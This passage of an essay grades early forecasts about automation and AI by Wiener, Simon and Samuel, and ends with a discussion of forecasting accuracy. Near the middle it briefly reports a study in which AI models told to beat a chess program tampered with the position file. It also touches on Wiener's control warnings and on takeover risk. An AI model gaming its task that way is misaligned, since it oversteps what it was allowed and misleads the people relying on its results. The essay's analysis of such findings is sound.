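The chess claim comes from a note at the end of *Cybernetics*. Wiener described a machine that tries every legal move and reply for two or three moves ahead and scores each resulting position on things such as captured pieces. It then picks the move that gives the best result if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the machine. He expected it to beat careless players and lose to careful, skilled ones, so it "might very well" be as good as the vast majority of people.

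Wiener's 1948 prediction about chess was right. By 1967, Mac Hack was winning prizes against club players, and today a free program on a phone can beat the world champion. MIT Libraries (2011) also judged the claim correct, but cited a 1996 victory over Kasparov by "Deep Thought". The computer was Deep Blue, and it lost that year's match. The claim could be correct without a win over Kasparov, since most people play chess badly or not at all.

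Wiener's best evidence for machines that outplay their makers was Samuel's checkers program. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described teaching an IBM 704 computer to improve with experience. As Wiener explained in his 1960 article, the program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, went through its old games, and worked out which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

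That much was already true, so it earns little credit as a prediction. Wiener's broader thesis was that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that nobody could foresee a definite limit to the process. This has held up well. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, although none of its programmers could play at his level.

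Wiener sometimes exaggerated what existing machines could do. Dreyfus accused him of overstating the strength of chess programs but left out Wiener's next sentence, which admitted that they could "commit absurdities", and Papert defends Wiener against the charge. But in the same essay, Wiener claimed that checkers programs already played better than a master until the end game. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's program won a single famous game, in 1962, and people exaggerated the achievement until many researchers wrongly believed checkers was a solved problem.

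Wiener was more careful about dates for chess. In 1960 some of his friends expected a program of master strength in 10 to 25 years, and it took roughly 23. The credit goes to his friends, because Wiener repeated their estimate but declined to make his own, saying he was not a chess expert.

Wiener based his warning about speed on the argument that we can control something only if we see what it is doing and react in time. He imagined a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A similar failure happened much faster in August 2012, when faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, before its staff could stop the software.

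The prediction is right, but it is hard to refute because Wiener said only that we "may not know" when to turn a machine off. It still deserves some credit for difficulty, since a leading expert rejected the article's argument within months of its publication.

Wiener made the claim about unwanted results most simply in the 1949 essay, where he wrote that machines will do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He often illustrated it with *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In 1954 he gave an example from chess. A machine that can learn may turn "without notice" into one that does something else entirely if its designers have not built in the rules of the game as fixed limits.

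Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) later reported almost exactly this in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told AI models to win against a powerful chess program, and some of the models tampered with the file that stored the position instead of trying to win by playing.

Wiener's claim is too strong if a grader reads it literally. He wrote that when people communicate a purpose incompletely, the results "will be unsatisfactory", but millions of people now give language models vague instructions every day and usually get something they can use. The claim is correct if the grader reads it charitably, to mean that incomplete instructions will sometimes lead capable machines to do serious things nobody wanted.

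Wiener's most alarming example remains untested, because nobody is known to have let a learning machine decide when to launch a nuclear attack. He thought it "quite in the cards" that such machines would help make that decision after training on war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

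Wiener concluded that we "had better be quite sure" about the purpose we put into a machine. Modern writers on AI safety are most likely to find this sentence prescient, but it is advice. Wiener would not have been wrong if everyone had ignored it, so his hit rate should instead include the prediction behind it, which is listed separately.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener's article in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he claims that a machine has no will, that it puts out only what people have put in unless it malfunctions, that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from them, and that it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise either believes in magic or thinks human will is an illusion.

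The claim about will is not a forecast, because no outcome could settle it. Two people could agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has a will.

Whether Samuel was right that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in depends on what counts as putting something in. Wiener had quoted this common objection in his article and rejected it. Samuel was right if he meant only that a machine's behaviour follows from its program and its data, which is true of any possible computer. But if he meant that a machine cannot produce anything its makers did not know or foresee, his own checkers program was an early counterexample.

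Samuel's point about intentions fits the evidence but does not refute Wiener. When a model tampers with the chess position, it is following a subsidiary aim derived from the instruction to win, as Samuel described. The researchers told it to win without specifying how. Wiener had already compared machines to magic that grants wishes literally, and his warning did not require machines to have purposes of their own, so the two men disagreed less on this point than they thought.

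The last claim is the easiest to test. Samuel wrote that a machine "will not and cannot" act until it has instructions on how to proceed. Programmers of today's language models write instructions for learning from examples, not for proving a theorem or translating a letter. Samuel was wrong if he meant instructions for the task itself. If instructions for learning are enough, he was right, but his claim no longer gives any reassurance about what the machine will learn to do.

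Under the rules used for Wiener, one of Samuel's claims is untestable, one is compatible with Wiener's warning, and two are false if read strictly and trivial if read generously. Samuel does better on unemployment, where his 1981 remark about the growing demand for data processing explains part of what Wiener missed.

### The verdicts

Of Wiener's eight claims, one is untested and one is not a forecast. On a strict reading, three of the other six are right and three are wrong. On a generous reading, four are right and two are wrong. He gave dates for only two claims, the ones about the factory and the depression, and both failed, so none of the successful claims had a deadline.

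| Claim | Strict reading | Generous reading | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic factories within ten to twenty years | Factories without workers by 1970: not met | Widespread by 1980: not met | Wrong | At least 3.8 |
| Unemployment worse than in the 1930s | By 1969 or 1970: not met | By 1980: not met | Wrong | At least 3.8 |
| Average person has nothing to sell once machines take over routine judgment | Condition not met | Condition not met | Untested | – |
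| Machine plays chess as well as most people | Met by 1967 | Met by 1967 | Right | – |
| Learning machines outplay their makers | Met at checkers before he wrote | Met at Go, a much harder game | Right | – |
| Machines too fast for people to correct in time | Can happen: met | Causes serious harm: met | Right | – |
| Incomplete instructions give unwanted results | Always: not met | Sometimes, with serious effects: met | Wrong if strict, right if generous | – |
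| Make sure the machine's purpose is the one you want | Advice | Advice | Not a forecast | – |

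## Whether cautious warners did better than optimists

Wiener got a larger share of his claims right than Simon did, but mainly because he put dates on fewer of them. The labels "cautious warner" and "optimist" also fit the two men badly, since Wiener expected automation to arrive about as quickly as Simon did.

### The ranking under different rules

Simon has 11 claims to score and Wiener has six, not counting untested claims and advice. The scores for two of Simon's claims depend on whether they are read literally or charitably. His description of the firm of 1985 had only partly come true by that year, so it earns half a point on a literal reading and a full point on a charitable one. His claim that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future" is left out as unresolved on a literal reading and counts as right on a charitable one.

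| Rule | Simon | Wiener | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading, dated claims only | 0.5 of 8 (6%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | Simon, by 6 points |
| Literal reading, all claims | 2.5 of 10 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | Wiener, by 25 points |
| Charitable reading, all claims | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | Wiener, by 21 points |
| Employment only | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Simon |
| Chess only | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Wiener |
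| Learning machines only, charitable reading | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Neither |

Simon leads on dated claims only because of the half point for his prediction about the firm of 1985. Wiener's lead on the charitable reading is more robust. If the grader drops the two claims that were already true when made (Simon's about music and Wiener's about learning machines), Simon scores 40% and Wiener 60%. If the grader instead gives Simon's "visible future" a deadline of 1980, Simon's score falls to 36% and Wiener leads by 30 points.

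Employment is the fairest comparison because Brozen and Wiener disagreed about it directly. Brozen quotes Wiener as predicting "a decade or more of ruin and despair". Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, an edited lecture from 1965, counters that the number of Americans in civilian jobs rose from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955. Those figures end too early to test the forecast fully, since Wiener had allowed up to twenty years, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. According to UBS Center's *The Rise of the Machines*, workers moved from the most automated sectors to others, and unemployment did not rise dramatically.

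Their claims about the longer run, when machines can do most human work, are still untested, so Simon has been proved right only about the twentieth century.

Wiener scores higher on chess because he made an easier prediction, with a lower standard of play and no deadline. His lead reflects his willingness to claim less more than any better understanding of chess programs.

Simon and Wiener largely agreed about learning machines. In his 1957 talk, as Conversable Economist quotes it, Simon said that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". Wiener thought machines that learn could overcome some of their designers' limitations. They differed on what would follow. None of Simon's scored claims is about people losing control of such machines, so he can't be compared with Wiener on that subject, where Wiener had successes.

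### How dates affect the ranking

Separating dated from undated claims changes the picture. On the charitable reading, the scores are:

| Claims | Simon | Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Undated | 3 of 3 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| All | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Simon did better than Wiener on dated claims and equally well on undated ones, yet he did worse overall. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups of different sizes reverses a comparison. Simon gave dates for 73% of his scored claims and Wiener for only 33%. If Wiener had dated the same share of his claims as Simon and kept his success rate in each group, his hit rate would have been (8 × 0% + 3 × 100%) / 11 = 27%. This figure is only an illustration, because Wiener's two dated claims were closely linked and a third might have succeeded.

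The same bias favours anyone who warns without a date over anyone who promises a machine by a certain year. In defence of the warners, sometimes nobody can honestly name a date. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give the example of earthquakes. The forces in the ground can balance for years until a tiny change upsets them, so scientists may never be able to predict the time and place, but people can still prepare. An earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 181 people in February 2011, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before killed hundreds of thousands. Gardner and Tetlock attribute the difference to construction, because New Zealand had built to withstand an earthquake whenever it came.

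Wiener gave no date for master-level chess, but he dated automatic factories despite admitting that he was no expert on the economics. He would have done better to follow his own rule and leave the factories undated too.

A warner can give odds for a disaster without knowing when it will happen. *Long range subjective probability* describes how to score experts' estimates of the risk that national borders or countries' status as nuclear powers would change over long periods. The experts gave their estimates in 1988 and 1997, and the last results came in 2022. A warner could similarly give a certain disaster a 10% chance of happening within 25 years. With enough forecasts like that, a grader could check the warner's calibration. Wiener gave no odds for his warnings about control, so we can say that he identified real problems but not how well he judged their likelihood.

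### Two meanings of caution

A cautious person may expect progress to be slow or expect it to do harm, and people who are cautious in one way need not be cautious in the other. The five main figures in these disputes compare as follows:

| Author | How soon? | How harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Soon, for automatic factories | Very |
| Simon | Soon | Not very, at least for jobs |
| Good | Soon | Beneficial if people can control it |
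| Dreyfus | Not with digital computers | Not his main concern |
| Samuel | No advance forecast | Not very |

Wiener and Simon do not differ on how soon machines would be able to do human work. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) even presents Simon as repeating Wiener's warning. Wiener had written that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour, and Simon agreed that machines would soon be technically able to do both kinds of work, but he disagreed with Wiener about what would happen to the workers.

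Good is hard to call either a warner or an optimist. He began his 1965 article by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he said it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Samuel rejected Wiener's fears in 1960, but his remark that factories had proved harder to automate than Wiener expected dates from 1981, too late to count as a forecast.

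None of the five combined slow progress with serious harm, but this view was probably common. In Michie's 1972 poll, about 74% of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years, and about half saw more than a negligible risk of a takeover. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 24% (74 + 50 − 100) must have held both views.

For several decades, the people who expected slow progress were more accurate about speed. Wiener's factories, Good's explosion in science and most of Simon's machines took, or are taking, at least three times as long as predicted. Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would disappoint, but wrong about what digital computers could eventually do. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that people may overlook this sort of error because confidently asserting that AI won't arrive soon feels like ordinary scientific scepticism, as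 merely doubting it does. But the confident assertion is a forecast, and a grader should treat it like any other.

Whether cautious authors were right about harm depends on which harm they warned about. Wiener was wrong about unemployment but largely right about control.

### What larger studies found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best evidence on whether optimists or pessimists forecast better. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, as he recounts in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. He published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

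*Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes how experts divided ten points among possible outcomes, typically three, according to how likely each seemed. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts barely beat Tetlock's imaginary chimpanzee, which gave every outcome an equal chance. They did much better than a group of university students, but worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue.

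Good and bad forecasters in Tetlock's study differed in how they reasoned, not in whether they were optimists or pessimists. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes a later account of the study, in which the weaker group included both people who thought the world was running out of everything and people who thought technology would always find a substitute. Tetlock called the weaker forecasters hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to everything and were very sure of it. The stronger ones, whom he called foxes, combined ideas from many sources and doubted their own conclusions.

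According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, moderates forecast better than either extreme optimists or extreme pessimists. Both extremes exaggerated the chance of change, optimists for the better and pessimists for the worse. Simon's ten-year forecasts and Wiener's prediction of a depression fit this pattern.

Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from mistakes. When a forecast failed, they changed their minds by only 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Foxes changed theirs by 59%. At these rates, if a failed forecast should reduce someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a hedgehog would still be about 72% confident and a fox about 56%.

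The evidence that Simon and Wiener were hedgehogs is mixed. Wiener said in 1963 that events were proving him right about unemployment, and Simon wrote in 1998 that he would make his four forecasts again. But Simon had also revised his chess forecast to 40 years, and Wiener had become less pessimistic about business managers by 1954. It would be fairer to rate their style of thinking from writings that contain no forecasts, because a grader who labels them only after seeing which forecasts failed would be reasoning circularly.

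One of Tetlock's findings is a reason to average the forecasts of optimists and pessimists rather than choose between them. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Someone in 1960 who averaged Simon's and Wiener's views on employment would have avoided the worst of Wiener's mistake. Averaging their views on the speed of automation would not have helped, since both expected it too soon.

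Tetlock's experts mostly answered questions about politics and economics over fairly short periods, so his results may not carry over to new technology. Luu looked at futurists, who are more like the early writers on AI, and found that well-known pessimists seemed no more accurate than optimists. Many of the pessimists were too vague to score, and those who were specific tended to predict disasters that didn't happen. Luu calls this a quick, informal look and gives no hit rates, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Tetlock's results.

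Luu's main example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and he later denied having made predictions at all. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famines, because he had written that they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Because he gave dates and ruled out that excuse in advance, his forecast failed as plainly as Simon's about chess.

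### Why accuracy and usefulness need separate scores

A warning can be worth making even if the disaster will probably not happen. For example, a town's main employer may automate its factory, and there is a 10% chance that this will cause a crisis costing the town $400 million. A retraining programme would cost $10 million and halve the damage. On average it would save 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million, twice its cost. The town should pay for it, although nine times out of ten there will be no crisis and the programme will seem to have been a waste.

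The Brier score doesn't account for how much harm a wrong forecast does. It gives the same penalty, 0.81, to someone who puts 90% on a disaster that doesn't happen and someone who puts 10% on a disaster that does. The second mistake could do far more harm.

That does not justify exaggerating. An adviser who says 90% instead of 10% to get people's attention can expect a worse Brier score, and could lead the town to spend up to $180 million (0.90 × $200 million) on a precaution worth only $20 million. A warning can be both useful and accurate as long as its author states the low probability.

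Tetlock and Mellers (2011) recommend keeping judgments of probability separate from judgments of value when assessing intelligence agencies, which people blame both for false alarms and for missed threats. Without this separation, forecasters can excuse almost any failed warning. Some of Tetlock's experts said they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. He adjusted the scores to allow for this, but the hedgehogs still did worse.

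A usefulness score would be based on what the author wanted people to do, what it would have cost and how much harm it could have prevented. Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther scores higher on usefulness than on accuracy. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes a history according to which more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. National unemployment stayed far below the level Wiener predicted, but a union that had planned for automation might still have helped many of those members.

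False alarms also do harm, even when nobody spends money on them. In his 1966 letter, Simon complained that fear of automation used up "worrying capacity" that people should save for population, poverty and the bomb. Gardner and Tetlock raise a similar problem with asteroids. Tracking most of them would cost a few hundred million dollars, while a string of defences in orbit would cost a few trillion, and choosing between them requires knowing roughly how likely an impact is. Wiener told his readers only that mass unemployment was "perfectly clear", which gave them no way to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

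### What two men and 17 claims can establish

These records settle some narrow questions. Simon was right and Wiener was wrong about mass unemployment in their own century. Both underestimated how long automation would take, and Wiener saw control problems that Samuel, a leading expert, dismissed.

The 17 scored claims are not enough to show that warners are better forecasters than optimists. On the charitable reading, nine of them came true. If we assigned those nine successes to the claims at random, Wiener would get at least four of them 37% of the time, so his lead could easily be luck. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the claims as independent. A researcher would need about 80 independent claims from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 21 percentage points at the usual level of statistical significance.

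The claims would also have to come from many authors. Simon and Wiener had different training, which could explain the difference in their results just as well as Simon's optimism or Wiener's caution. With only one author on each side, the warner would score higher about half the time even if outlook had no effect on accuracy.
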